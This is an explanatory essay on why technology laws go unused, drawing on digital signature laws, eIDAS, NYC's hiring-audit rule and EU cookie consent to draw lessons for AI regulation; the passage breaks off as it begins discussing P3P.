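# Why some technology regulations go unused and what that means for AI rules

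## How a law can be in force and still go unused

Legislatures sometimes pass technology laws that hardly anyone uses. In 1995 the US state of Utah enacted the country's first comprehensive law on digital signatures, which use cryptography to show who signed an electronic document. The Act set rules for the companies that would vouch for signers' identities. Ten years later a state senator planned to repeal it. Phil Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* that this was "not a bad thing since it's not being used". The repeal took effect on 1 May 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

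A law or legal scheme goes unused when it is in force but the people its drafters had in mind do not take it up, follow it or activate it. This includes more than disobedience, since nobody breaks an optional scheme by staying out of it. The older cases matter for artificial intelligence because lawmakers are now writing AI rules that also rely on technical standards, audits, labels and voluntary certificates.

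### Four kinds of non-use

Utah's Act set up a digital signature scheme that no one was required to use. The only sign of trouble was that nobody joined.

A law may also impose a duty that nobody visibly follows, in which case somebody may be breaking it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 may have ignored the law or may not have used such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders see no sign of compliance and cannot tell whether the rule applied.

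Formal compliance means doing what a rule's text asks without achieving the rule's purpose, so a rule can be widely followed and have little effect. This can happen because the rule is badly designed. Parker (2000), in *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure*, a study for the OECD, gives the example of a rule that mandates a technology that does not do the job. The way officials apply a rule can also lead to formal compliance. Parker cites Bardach and Kagan's interviews with business people subject to environmental and workplace safety law, in which those who found the regulators legalistic tended to cut back to the minimum the rules required. Formal compliance is the hardest kind of non-use to detect from statistics, because the compliance figures look good.

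The last kind is a legal mechanism that nobody brings into force. British Acts of Parliament often let ministers choose when a provision starts. Section 15 of the Care Act 2014, which provides for a lifetime cap on what people pay for social care, still has no start date after more than a decade, according to the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026). Section 15 is not itself in force, but the Act containing it is, and the unused part is the minister's power to start the section. Such powers are reasonable because governments need time to set up public bodies, write detailed regulations and find the money. However, the courts can do little if the delay never ends. In 1995 the House of Lords held that ministers may not lawfully decide never to start a provision, but no court can start it for them.

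A prohibition with no prosecutions may belong to none of these kinds, because it may be working. Parker reports that very small Mexican firms skip many official registrations but largely do pay the Christmas bonus, a custom so well established that they would probably pay it without a law. If an inspector found no cases to bring over the bonus, it would be because firms were paying it. People's conduct is therefore a better test of a law than the number of cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, adds a ban on AI systems meant for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If regulators have fined nobody under it five years from now, the apps may have disappeared or the regulators may not have looked for them. Counting the apps still on offer would help show which.

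A later law can also make an earlier one redundant, which is partly what happened in Utah. The National Notary Association gives two causes for the Act's downfall. In 2000 a uniform state act and a federal statute were both neutral on signature technology, which left Utah's commitment to a single technology out of step. The technology had also failed to catch on in the state. If people had never used the Act before 2000, it had already failed by the time the later laws arrived. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, called digital IDs "a stillborn technology" and blamed online sellers, who did not want to make customers register again. That is one columnist's judgement, but it suggests the Act was already going unused when the later laws made it redundant.

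### Why use is hard to count

The natural measure of a scheme's use is the uptake rate, which is the number of parties using it divided by the number who could or should use it. The first number can often be found by counting certificates or published reports, but the second is harder to establish. Wright and colleagues found 18 reports among 391 employers, about 5 per cent of the sample, but no reliable source for the share of employers that use automated hiring tools. The uptake rate among employers the law binds is therefore unknown. It would be 45 per cent if only 40 of the 391 had a tool within the law, and 6 per cent if 300 did.

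Governments, too, often don't know which parts of their own statutes are in force. In 1993 the Lord Chancellor was asked which Acts passed since 1920 still awaited implementation in whole or in part. He replied that an accurate list would cost too much and that the number was "about 120" (Hansard, 1993). In 2022 the House of Lords Library estimated that 480 Acts from 1960 to 2020 had at least one provision that had never been fully in force, a figure the Hansard Society quotes. The two figures cover different periods and rest on very different efforts at counting, so they are weak evidence of whether ministers have become slower. The Cabinet Office has said it keeps no central record of what has been brought into force, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. New Zealand, by contrast, publishes a table of provisions waiting for a start date. The New Zealand Law Society's *Legislation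 waits to be brought into force* (2017) used it to report that 23 Acts were on the list, one of them 25 years old.

Parker found that most governments had trouble collecting systematic data on compliance in areas other than taxation. A quarter-century later, the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* notes that fewer than half of OECD members build clear benchmarks and indicators into rules when designing them. Without these, evaluators have to reconstruct the baseline afterwards.

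Researchers can ask people directly, but few will admit to breaking a law. Elffers and colleagues (2003), in *Explaining regulatory non-compliance*, got round this with a randomized response survey. In a common version of the method, each respondent secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever the truth, and answers honestly otherwise. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate because the die forces about one-sixth of the sample to say "yes" and leaves about two-thirds to answer honestly. If 30 per cent say "yes", the estimated true rate is (0.30 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 20 per cent. The method still needs a list of people to whom the law applies, so it helps estimate how many of them break the law but not how many people the law covers.

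### The tools these laws rely on

Six legal and technical tools recur in technology law. People often run them together, although they do different work.

| Tool | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A published specification of how to build or do something | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems |
| Certification | A third party's written statement that a product, service or organisation meets set criteria | A certificate that a company's AI management meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
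| Audit | An examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a report | New York's yearly check of how hiring tools treat applicants by race and gender |
| Label | A mark or notice that gives the public a fact about a product or a piece of content | A notice on a video that AI generated it |
| Safe harbour | A rule that shields a party from some liability if it follows a named procedure | US copyright law's protection for websites that take down infringing material on notice |
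| Presumption of conformity | The legal benefit of following certain standards: authorities must treat the product as meeting the law unless they can show otherwise | A high-risk AI system that follows an officially cited EU standard on human oversight |

In the EU, only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. A European standards body writes these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities. Under *Article 40* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a system gets the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A company can therefore follow a well-known standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and get no legal benefit from it. The Commission considers that standard's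 aims out of line with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and has asked for a new standard.

### Five conditions of use

Scholars of regulation have produced several lists of reasons why people do or do not comply. In Parker's list, the people a rule addresses must know and understand it, be willing to follow it, and be able to. An earlier OECD report named eight causes of failure, among them cost, weak deterrence and a collapse of belief in the law. In *Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen ask 14 questions they developed from the "Table of Eleven", a checklist made for the Dutch Ministry of Justice.

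These lists mainly concern duties. The five conditions below are a new grouping of the same causes that also fits voluntary schemes.

Readiness comes first, because no one can use a rule until the standards, bodies and dates it depends on exist. A current example is the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that standards for high-risk AI systems and national arrangements for assessing conformity came late, which made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected. They moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, partly so that companies would have the standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

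A party must also accept that the rule applies to it, which is the condition of coverage. Much depends on how the rule defines its terms and who applies those definitions. The AI Act, for example, treats some systems as high-risk because they are "safety components" of a product. The Omnibus narrows that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the provider determines the intended purpose. This makes the definition clearer, but it also leaves an important part of the classification to the company that would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

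A rule must also offer gain, meaning that using it has to benefit people more than the alternatives, including carrying on as before. For online shops in 2002, carrying on was tolerable. A $50 cap on credit-card liability propped up online trade, Udell wrote, and sellers wrote off fraud as a cost of doing business. When the alternative is to escape the rules, people will rearrange their affairs to do so. Parker cites a World Bank study of Mexican micro-firms in which regulation cost the average owner 32 per cent of value added. It would have cost 58 per cent if owners had not avoided hiring paid workers and operating from fixed premises. Poor gain thus led to poor coverage, because owners kept themselves outside the rules.

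Many technology rules work only if a second party also acts (the counterpart condition). A digital signature is of little use if the bank or land registry receiving it will not accept it, and a warning notice achieves nothing if no reader acts on it. Parker and Nielsen raise a similar point when they ask whether customers or trading partners would refuse to deal with a business that does not comply. Such pressure helps when compliance is a duty, and it may be the whole reason to join when a scheme is optional.

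The remaining condition is that someone can detect non-use and penalize it. Among the Mexican micro-firms, retailers registered most often, perhaps because officials could most easily spot unregistered ones. More detailed rules do not necessarily make checking easier. Parker describes a comparison of nursing home regulation in the United States, which had more than 500 federal standards, and Australia, which had 31 broad ones. Australian inspectors rated homes more reliably because they could gather evidence on every standard and discuss it with each other and the staff.

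### When compliance pays

A simple decision rule puts these conditions on one scale. A party complies when

B + pF > C + L

Here B is the benefit of complying, such as extra sales or a faster procedure. The probability of a penalty for not complying is p, and F is the size of that penalty, so pF is the expected penalty. C is the cost of complying, in fees, staff time and delay. L is the new liability that complying creates, for instance when a published audit gives evidence to somebody who might sue. All of these except p are sums of money over the same period.

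A party that complies ends up with B − C − L, while one that does not ends up, on average, with −pF. Complying is therefore better when B − C − L > −pF, which rearranges to the rule above.

The pF term comes from the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats the number of offences as a function of the probability of conviction, the punishment and other influences on the choice to offend. Polinsky and Shavell's *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008) sets out the simplest case, in which a person offends when the gain exceeds the chance of detection (p) times the fine (F). If the authorities wrongly let off a share *a* of the guilty people they investigate and wrongly punish a share *c* of the innocent, the deterrent falls to (1 − *a* − *c*)pF. Some guilty people escape the fine and some innocent people pay it, so people gain less by obeying the law. With *a* at 30 per cent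 and *c* at 10 per cent, the deterrent is 40 per cent weaker.

In this arithmetic, a small chance of a large fine can equal a large chance of a small one. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more than the size of the penalty, and shows that this would follow if offenders like taking risks. That evidence concerned felonies, and companies may behave differently. The distinction matters little for most unused rules, because the chance of a penalty, p, is close to zero and no plausible fine, F, is large enough to make up for it. New York's penalties run up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. But enforcement depends on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. An employer that put its yearly risk at one in a thousand would face an expected penalty of about $550, probably less than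 an outside auditor's fee. Complying also brings legal exposure, L, because no federal body had offered a safe harbour for the published figures, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fine.

The other conditions affect the same variables. Missing standards raise C or make it impossible to estimate. A party that believes the law doesn't apply to it treats p as zero. An unwilling counterpart removes B, which matters most for optional schemes, where F is zero and the test becomes B > C + L. The test fits least well where a minister decides whether to activate a provision, because the gains and losses are then political and nobody can estimate their value.

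The deterrence model also leaves out much of how people behave. *Integrating norms, knowledge and social ties into the deterrence model of cartels*, a survey of Dutch businesses by van Stekelenburg, Dijkstra and colleagues, found that personal norms predicted attitudes to future collusion more strongly than anything else it measured. Elffers and colleagues studied two Dutch laws and found that social norms mattered alongside benefits and deterrence.

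The evidence on ignorance conflicts. Elffers and colleagues found no role for knowledge of the rules, while in the cartel survey better knowledge went with stronger deterrence. Parker cites an evaluation carried out two years after Norway required all employers to run an internal control system for safety and the environment. In it, 43 per cent of managers in small companies had never heard of the requirement, compared with 6 per cent in large companies. Only 100 managers took part, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowledge probably matters most for new and obscure rules, and most AI rules are new. A manager who has never heard of a law cannot weigh p against C. Parker and Nielsen add that people often learn of a rule only when the authorities act against one of their peers, so a regulator that never enforces a rule also keeps it obscure.

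A regulator also can't assume that raising p and F will leave everything else unchanged. Parker cites studies of coal mines, nursing homes and environmental regulation in which strict, coercive inspection often reduced the goodwill of firms that had been willing to comply.

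## Electronic signature laws and the need for others to join

Signing electronically was nearly always optional. Nobody faced a fine for using paper, so deterrence had almost no effect on whether people used the electronic signature laws of the 1990s. A signature scheme had to be worth its users' money and effort, which depended largely on whether other people would accept the signatures.

### How a digital signature works

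Lawyers use "electronic signature" for anything electronic that does the job of a handwritten one, including a name typed under an email. A digital signature is one technology for doing this, and it uses a pair of very large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. The two are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one should take an impossible amount of computing.

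To sign a document, the signer's software runs it through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a different hash. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the document. The recipient's software computes the document's hash again, applies the public key to the signature and compares the two results. If they match, somebody holding the private key signed exactly this text.

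RSA, a widely used method, works even with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7 and the document's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Anyone could forge this signature, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11 and a forger can use those factors to work out the private key. Real keys use a number hundreds of digits long, which is far harder to factor.

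The recipient also needs to know who holds the private key. A certification authority, which is a company or public body, checks a person's identity and issues a certificate, an electronic record linking a given public key to that person. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key. The recipient verifies this signature in the same way as the signer's and checks that the certificate has not expired or been cancelled. Engineers call this system of keys, certificates and authorities a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

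A thief who has somebody's signing card and its PIN can still produce signatures that pass every check, because the checks confirm which key was used but not who used it. Lawmakers set out to decide who should bear the loss when that happens.

### What the laws added

Supporters of digital signature laws had in mind two strangers who meet on the internet and want to make a contract. The strangers would like to agree beforehand on how to prove their identities and who pays if someone steals a key, but they have no trustworthy channel for making that first agreement. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, calls this a problem of infinite regress and explains that many supporters thought only legislation could end it, by fixing liabilities in advance.

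Utah enacted the first digital signature law on 9 March 1995. Biddle (2017), in *Misplaced Priorities*, calls it "complex and ambitious". A state agency licensed certification authorities that met certain conditions, including posting a financial guarantee. An authority could operate without a licence, but only a licensed authority's certificates carried the Act's main benefit, a presumption in court that a signature belonged to the person named in the certificate. A licensed authority that followed the rules was not liable for losses from forged signatures, and it could cap its liability for errors in a certificate at an amount stated in that certificate.

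The Act reduced the liability term, L, in the decision rule for certification authorities and raised it for their customers. Signers took on a legal duty to guard the key and faced a presumption against them in any dispute. With an ordinary paper contract, the party relying on a disputed signature generally has to prove it genuine. A cautious Utah resident who understood the Act therefore had a reason to keep signing on paper.

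The Utah Legislature rewrote nearly all of the Act in 1996 and amended two of its sections as late as 2005, according to *S.B. 20*, the 2006 bill that repealed it. Lawmakers were therefore still updating the Act when, by Windley's account, it was not in use.

The European Union adopted Directive 1999/93/EC in December 1999. Several member states had passed or proposed their own signature laws, and the EU feared that differing requirements would split the market. The Directive covered three classes of signature.

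| Class | What it takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that identify the signer and belong to other data, such as a typed name or a PIN | A court may not reject it merely because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signer, means of signing under the signer's sole control, and a way to detect later changes; in practice, a digital signature | Same as a simple signature |
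| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a secure device, usually a smart card, and backed by a certificate that meets the Directive's strictest requirements | Equal to a handwritten signature |

The Directive let each country decide which documents needed a signature. A country could therefore recognise the qualified signature as equal to a handwritten one and still require paper for certain contracts.

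### Few people signed

In early 2001 the number of internet contracts that relied on digital signature certificates was "trivially small in number, if not actually zero", Winn wrote. Since 1998 VeriSign, one supplier of certificates, had installed more than 25,000 server certificates at financial institutions but only about 345 client certificates. Server certificates secure the connection to a website, while client certificates identify the person using it. The technology was thus succeeding when software could run it in the background, but not when a person had to sign something.

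Winn did find one group using certificates to make contracts. Companies reserving capacity on American electricity lines identified themselves with certificates because federal regulators required it, and they did this within a closed system that had its own rules. Journalists nonetheless kept calling digital signatures the most common form of electronic signature. Winn suspected that they were repeating publicity, and a database search turned up more than 60 press releases about pilot projects between 1995 and 2001. Much of Winn's own evidence comes from the trade press, so "zero" is a rough figure. One correspondent disputed it by pointing to a small contracting system, but that system did not use certification authorities.

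The European record is similar. The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) concluded that use of qualified signatures had been "much less than expected". Where a country had issued many qualified certificates, the government had almost always promoted them. Poland's economy ministry counted around 200,000 active certificates in 2009, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the country's population of 38 million.

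Having a certificate also doesn't mean using it. In 2001, Poland decided that citizens could deal electronically with public offices only by qualified signature, and by 2008 most public bodies had to buy or rent an electronic gateway to receive the signed documents. Kraków, a city of 750,000 people, was receiving about five such documents a year. The requirement did not create users, because residents could still take paper documents to the office.

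### Why the strict signature did not pay

According to the European Commission, electronic signatures got off to a slow start mainly for economic reasons. Companies that gave customers a means of signing had little incentive to make it work anywhere else. A bank that issues a login device saves money when its own customers use it. If the tax office starts accepting the same device, the bank gains little and may face a claim when an identity turns out to be false. The Commission reported that providers kept their devices for their own services "essentially for liability reasons". As a result, each certificate worked for only one application.

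The equipment also discouraged people from using qualified signatures, which normally required a smart card, a card reader and software to run them. In Poland a certificate cost about $100, which someone who wanted to file one form a year would never recover.

National rules added to the costs, because a supplier who wanted to sell across Europe had to satisfy requirements that differed from country to country. The Commission did not publish references to the Directive's technical standards until July 2003, three and a half years after the law's adoption. AI standards have since been delayed too. In the meantime, some countries wrote their own specifications and others waited. In Poland, four authorities started out with incompatible products, and by 2008 the country had fourteen file formats, only two of which worked with each other.

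The Commission also found that companies considered archiving digitally signed contracts too complex and uncertain. Some documents have to remain available for more than 30 years. A paper contract can sit in a drawer for that long, but certificates expire and software changes, so a digital archive needs procedures to keep each file readable and each signature verifiable.

Meanwhile, cheaper methods worked well enough. Most banks let personal customers log in with one-time passwords, and the Commission saw little sign of this changing. The law often required even less. Winn points out that many contracts are enforceable without any signature, and that a signature is only one kind of evidence that somebody meant to be bound. Winn found no law review articles on the law of signatures from before the 1990s, probably because signatures had caused little trouble. If so, digital signatures were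 expensive and solved a problem that few businesses had.

### Critical mass, with invented numbers

Several of these causes reinforced each other. Companies saw no reason to build services that accepted cards because few people had one, and people saw no reason to get a card because few services accepted it. Economists call the point at which this changes critical mass, the share of users above which joining is worthwhile for the next user without outside help.

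Suppose a signing card costs a small firm 50 a year, and the firm exchanges 100 documents a year with its customers and suppliers. Each document it can sign electronically saves 1 in printing and postage. These figures are invented. If a share *s* of the firm's counterparties accept the card, the firm saves 100 × *s*. The card pays only if 100*s* > 50, so more than half of the counterparties must accept it. In general, for a card that costs *c*, saves *v* per document and could be used on *n* documents, the threshold is

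*s\** = *c* / (*n* × *v*)

If every firm is like this one, the market can end up with every firm using the card or none. At 40 per cent acceptance, a firm pays 50 to save 40, so it gives up its card, which leaves the others with even fewer partners. At 60 per cent acceptance, it saves 60, so it keeps the card and others join. A scheme that starts with no users will not gain any, even if every firm would be better off if they all joined.

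Changing the invented numbers separates two problems that look alike from outside.

| Case | Yearly cost | Documents | Saving on each | Acceptance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 50 | 100 | 1.00 | More than 50% |
| Small firm, with the state paying 40 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | More than 10% |
| Large firm | 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 | More than 5% |
| Private person | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | Never pays |
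| Small firm that already has a free password saving 0.90 | 50 | 100 | 0.10 | Never pays |

In the first three cases, the counterpart condition is the obstacle, and a temporary push could remove it. The private person and the firm with a password would gain too little from the card. Even if everyone accepted it, the person would save 5 and the firm an extra 10, while the card would cost each of them 50. A campaign to reach critical mass would not help them unless the card became much cheaper or more useful.

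An electronic signature scheme might grow without outside help because large firms that would use it heavily can join when hardly anyone else has, and their presence makes it worthwhile for smaller firms to follow. This works only if the heavy users' cards are accepted outside their own systems. In Europe, the natural heavy users were banks, which were unwilling to share their cards.

It is hard to say from the European record alone which problem mattered more. The Commission wrote of critical mass, but it also described customers who were content with passwords, which suggests they had little to gain from electronic signatures. Countries that took other routes give better evidence.

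### American laws that required no card

The United States took a different approach at about the same time. In 1999, the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers from every state, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law for state legislatures to enact. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN) in 2000. Under both, a contract or signature does not lose its legal effect merely because it is electronic. Both define an electronic signature by the person's intent to sign, so clicking "I accept" can be enough.

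Winn preferred this approach because it let businesses work out their own methods through experience and private agreement. Winn also thought that laws written for dealings between strangers might interfere with closed systems, whose members had already agreed on their own rules. The laws' neutrality did not harm digital signatures. The National Notary Association noted that after Utah repealed its Act, notaries there could still use the technology under existing law.

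The comparison makes the American laws look a little better than they are. UETA and ESIGN set up no scheme that anyone had to join, so they could not fail the way Utah's did. They also leave courts to decide who clicked the button, from whatever evidence the parties have kept. The European Directive contained much the same rule for its lowest class of signature, and online shopping and banking grew under that rule in Europe too. But Europe also built an expensive upper tier for which there was little demand.

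### Countries that gave people the means to sign

When Windley wrote about the planned repeal in 2005, he suggested that Utah could make digital signatures work by becoming a certification authority itself and issuing a digital signature with every driver's licence. Estonia was already doing something similar. From 2002 it issued compulsory identity cards that could also sign documents, so residents did not have to decide whether a signing card was worth buying. The government also supplied common software and an open file format, so Estonia avoided the confusion of formats that Poland had.

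By about 2010 more than 77 per cent of Estonians had such a card, compared with the 0.5 per cent of Poles who had a qualified certificate. Both countries were under the same Directive, so it cannot explain the gap. But far fewer Estonians used the card than had one. Estonians can vote online by signing an encrypted ballot, but only 30,275 people, roughly one voter in twenty, did so in the March 2007 parliamentary election. One suggested explanation was that voters had to buy and install a card reader costing about $15. In the 2023 election slightly more than half of all votes were cast online.

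Free cards alone were therefore not enough to get people signing electronically, at least not quickly. In those sixteen years Estonians also gained many more services to sign for and the option of signing by mobile phone, which needs no card reader. The country is small, and its government tackled cost, formats and acceptance together, so it is impossible to tell from Estonia's experience which of them mattered most. That experience is still evidence against the idea that people simply dislike signing electronically.

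Sweden achieved wide adoption through its banks, which launched a shared credential, BankID, in 2003. Public offices and companies pay to rely on it, and it now has more than 8 million users in a country of about 10.5 million people. The liability problem that the Commission described could therefore be solved where banks could agree on common rules and charge for the service. Because the banks already had most adults as customers, any shop or agency that accepted BankID could reach them at once.

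### Did the Directive fail?

The European Commission considered the Directive's objectives "largely fulfilled" and saw no clear need to revise it, because all 25 member states had put its general principles into national law and courts could no longer dismiss a signature for being electronic. The Commission added that legislation does not generally aim to create market demand.

This is a reasonable defence of the rule on simple signatures. People had often questioned whether an electronic signature was valid, and the Directive gave them an answer. A rule of that kind can work without anybody noticing, much as the neutral American laws do.

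The defence is weaker for the qualified signature. The Directive was also meant to let signature products and services circulate freely across borders, but the Commission concedes in the same report that the market was too small to assess this properly. There was still too little case law to show how judges were treating electronic signatures. The Commission was also assessing its own work, and it changed its mind within six years. Its *Impact Assessment* (2012) called the harmonisation under the Directive "imperfect and incomplete".

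### Rights that people have not heard of

Changing the law on signatures may have little effect if people go on behaving as before. Germany has dropped the requirement for a handwritten signature in several everyday situations. Since 2016, customers have been able to cancel newspaper subscriptions and mobile phone contracts by email, and since 2018, consent to processing personal data has not required a signature.

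Rose, Hoffmann and Harhoff (2025), in *Digitalization and Signatures*, surveyed a representative sample of the German population about these rules. No more than 70 per cent of respondents answered any question correctly. *Why Reducing Bureaucracy Fails When It Comes to Signatures* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2026) reports that a third of respondents said a data consent form needs a signature to be binding, and 19 per cent did not know. About half therefore did not know the rule, although the institute's announcement also gives a figure of 40 per cent. Around 30 per cent did not give the right answer about cancelling contracts by email, and people with a legal background were more likely than other professionals to get this question wrong.

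The survey measured knowledge, so it cannot show how many people posted a letter because they did not know an email was enough. The paper's explanation for this ignorance is still persuasive. Lawmakers rarely run information campaigns about changes to private law, and a phone company has no reason to tell customers how easily they can leave.

Another reason may follow from Parker and Nielsen's point that people learn of a rule when the authorities act against one of their peers. Nobody gets into trouble for signing a form unnecessarily, so a relaxed rule produces no cases to learn from. A clinic can go on asking for ink on paper for years without finding out that it does not have to.

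In the Directive's early years, many companies wrongly believed that the law required qualified signatures for their services, and they planned for the cost and complexity. The qualified signature's legal status deterred them because they thought they could not go online without it. This ignorance differs from the kind that Elffers and colleagues studied, because these companies and consumers overestimated what the law demanded of them.

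### eIDAS and the digital identity wallet

The European Commission blamed the fragmented market partly on how member states had applied the Directive. Bulgaria had a "universal" electronic signature, Slovakia a "guaranteed" one and Poland a "secure" one. Governments could add their own requirements for dealings with public offices, and many did. In the Commission's example, a small Hungarian company bids online for a Portuguese public contract, has its signature refused and must send the bid by courier. The standards were also outdated, since they did not clearly cover signing by mobile phone.

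In 2014 the EU replaced the Directive with the eIDAS Regulation (electronic identification, authentication and trust services). A regulation applies directly, so member states no longer wrote 28 versions of the rules. A qualified signature from one member state now counted as qualified in all of them. eIDAS also covered electronic identity, which people use to log in and prove who they are. If a government notified its national identity scheme to the Commission, other countries' public services had to recognise it.

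Under eIDAS, member states could choose whether to notify their electronic identity schemes, and private companies did not have to accept them. When the Commission evaluated the Regulation in 2021, only 14 member states had notified a scheme, which left about 41 per cent of EU residents without an identity they could use across borders. The problem of needing others to join had moved from individual companies to governments.

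The EU responded in 2024 with an amendment often called eIDAS 2.0. It requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds documents such as an identity card, driving licence or diploma and lets the owner show them online. The wallet must also let people make qualified signatures free of charge, at least for private purposes. This removes the cost that kept the private person in the worked example from joining.

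The amendment also requires many companies to accept the wallet, whereas the Directive relied on them to accept each other's credentials voluntarily. Residents don't have to use the wallet and can continue to use other means of identification, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. Very large online platforms and regulated sectors such as banking and telecoms will probably have to accept it from December 2027 wherever they need strong proof of identity, according to *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity*, an unofficial guide that describes the exact start date as still subject to confirmation.

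Governments first have to deliver the wallets, which are due by 24 December 2026. In September only three states had done so, and the other 24 were set to miss the deadline, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a Latvian deputy state secretary, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still developing the certification requirements, and Latvia expected to launch in the first half of 2027.

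The two accounts differ partly because they may count different things. Residents of some countries can already install an app, but it may lack functions that the law requires. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet supplier iGrant.io, listed three wallets in production on 26 October. It marked two, Denmark's and Italy's, as "Live / Pending", and noted that the Danish app did not yet offer full wallet functions. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027, nine days late. Sweden will put a first version on a test platform in December for organisations to try. Most of these delays look short, and a wallet that arrives six months late could still succeed.

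Some governments can build on systems that people already use. Poland has promised to add wallet functions by the end of 2026 to its mObywatel app, which has nearly 10 million users, according to *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*. Italians can activate their wallet with SPID, a login system with 41.5 million registered users. But many of these people may find their familiar login good enough, as bank customers found the one-time password twenty years ago.

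Organisations that would accept digital wallets have doubts too. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes a report on a testing event in which fewer than a quarter of member states took part with wallet-enabled applications. The report found that companies and public bodies were ready to engage but wanted clear standards, a predictable way to join and enough users to make joining worthwhile. The Luxembourg government (2025) drew a similar lesson from a large pilot of six uses, including qualified signatures. Countries that had involved private companies early had advanced fastest, while the links between national systems worked but remained fragile.

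Awareness of the upcoming wallet was low in some countries, according to Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallets come online*. Low awareness may matter less than it did for Germany's relaxed signature rules, because a bank that must accept the wallet can also show it as a login option. But if that requirement starts on time, the first wallets will have been available for at least a year before banks and platforms have to accept them.

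## Cookie consent rules and browser signals that sites ignored

Unlike electronic signatures, which were optional, the EU's cookie rules bind any website that wants to track its visitors. Most sites responded with consent banners, most of which don't comply with the law. Engineers also built two systems that would have let browsers apply users' tracking preferences automatically. Thousands of websites sent faulty codes to the first, and nearly all websites ignored the second.

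### How cookies track people

A cookie is a small text file that a website asks the visitor's browser to store. As Klonick explains in *Ban Cookie Banners* (2025), a website does not automatically link one click to the same visitor's earlier clicks. An online shop, for example, uses a cookie to recognise the browser on the next page and keep the visitor's basket.

Advertising companies use cookies to recognise people across different sites. Suppose a news site and a shoe shop both carry adverts from the same network. When someone reads an article about knee injuries on the news site, the network stores a cookie containing a number in their browser. When they look at running shoes in the shop, the browser sends that number back, so the network can link the two visits. After a few hundred sites the network has a profile of that person, and advertisers will pay more to reach someone they know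 something about.

### From a right to refuse to prior consent

The first drafts of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, begun in 1997, did not mention cookies. In 2000 a Dutch member of the European Parliament proposed prohibiting them without the user's prior consent. Klonick recounts that the advertising industry lobbied to "save the cookies" and stressed how much online shopping depended on them. The Directive adopted in 2002 was a compromise that required sites to tell visitors about cookies and offer a right to refuse them, but allowed sites to set the cookies first.

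In 2009 the EU replaced users' right to refuse cookies with a requirement that sites get consent first, except for cookies that a service strictly needs. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, trace the change largely to a scandal over Sony music CDs that secretly installed anti-piracy software on customers' computers. Lawmakers therefore wrote the rule to cover storing or reading anything on a person's device, although the public came to know it as the cookie law.

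The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box does not qualify. Consent banners multiplied that year, though the duty had barely changed. The EU's Court of Justice later held that the older definition of consent was just as strict. Nouwens and colleagues think companies panicked about the new fines. Companies' estimate of the expected penalty, pF in the decision rule, had jumped before any regulator had done much, and regulators brought few tracking cases in the years that followed.

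### The browser setting that could not count as consent

The 2009 amendment's preamble suggested that users could give consent through their browser settings where this was technically possible and effective. A person would choose once, and every site would read that choice instead of showing a banner.

Consent through browser settings went almost unused because browsers at the time accepted cookies by default, so a site could not tell whether a user had chosen to accept them or had never opened the settings menu. In 2010 the EU's data protection authorities advised that such a default was not consent. For the settings to count, browsers would have had to refuse tracking cookies until the user decided otherwise, but the amended rules did not require browser makers to build this. Each website therefore had to ask for consent itself.

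### P3P and the codes that nobody checked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an earlier attempt at automation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, published it in the early 2000s as a common language for privacy policies.

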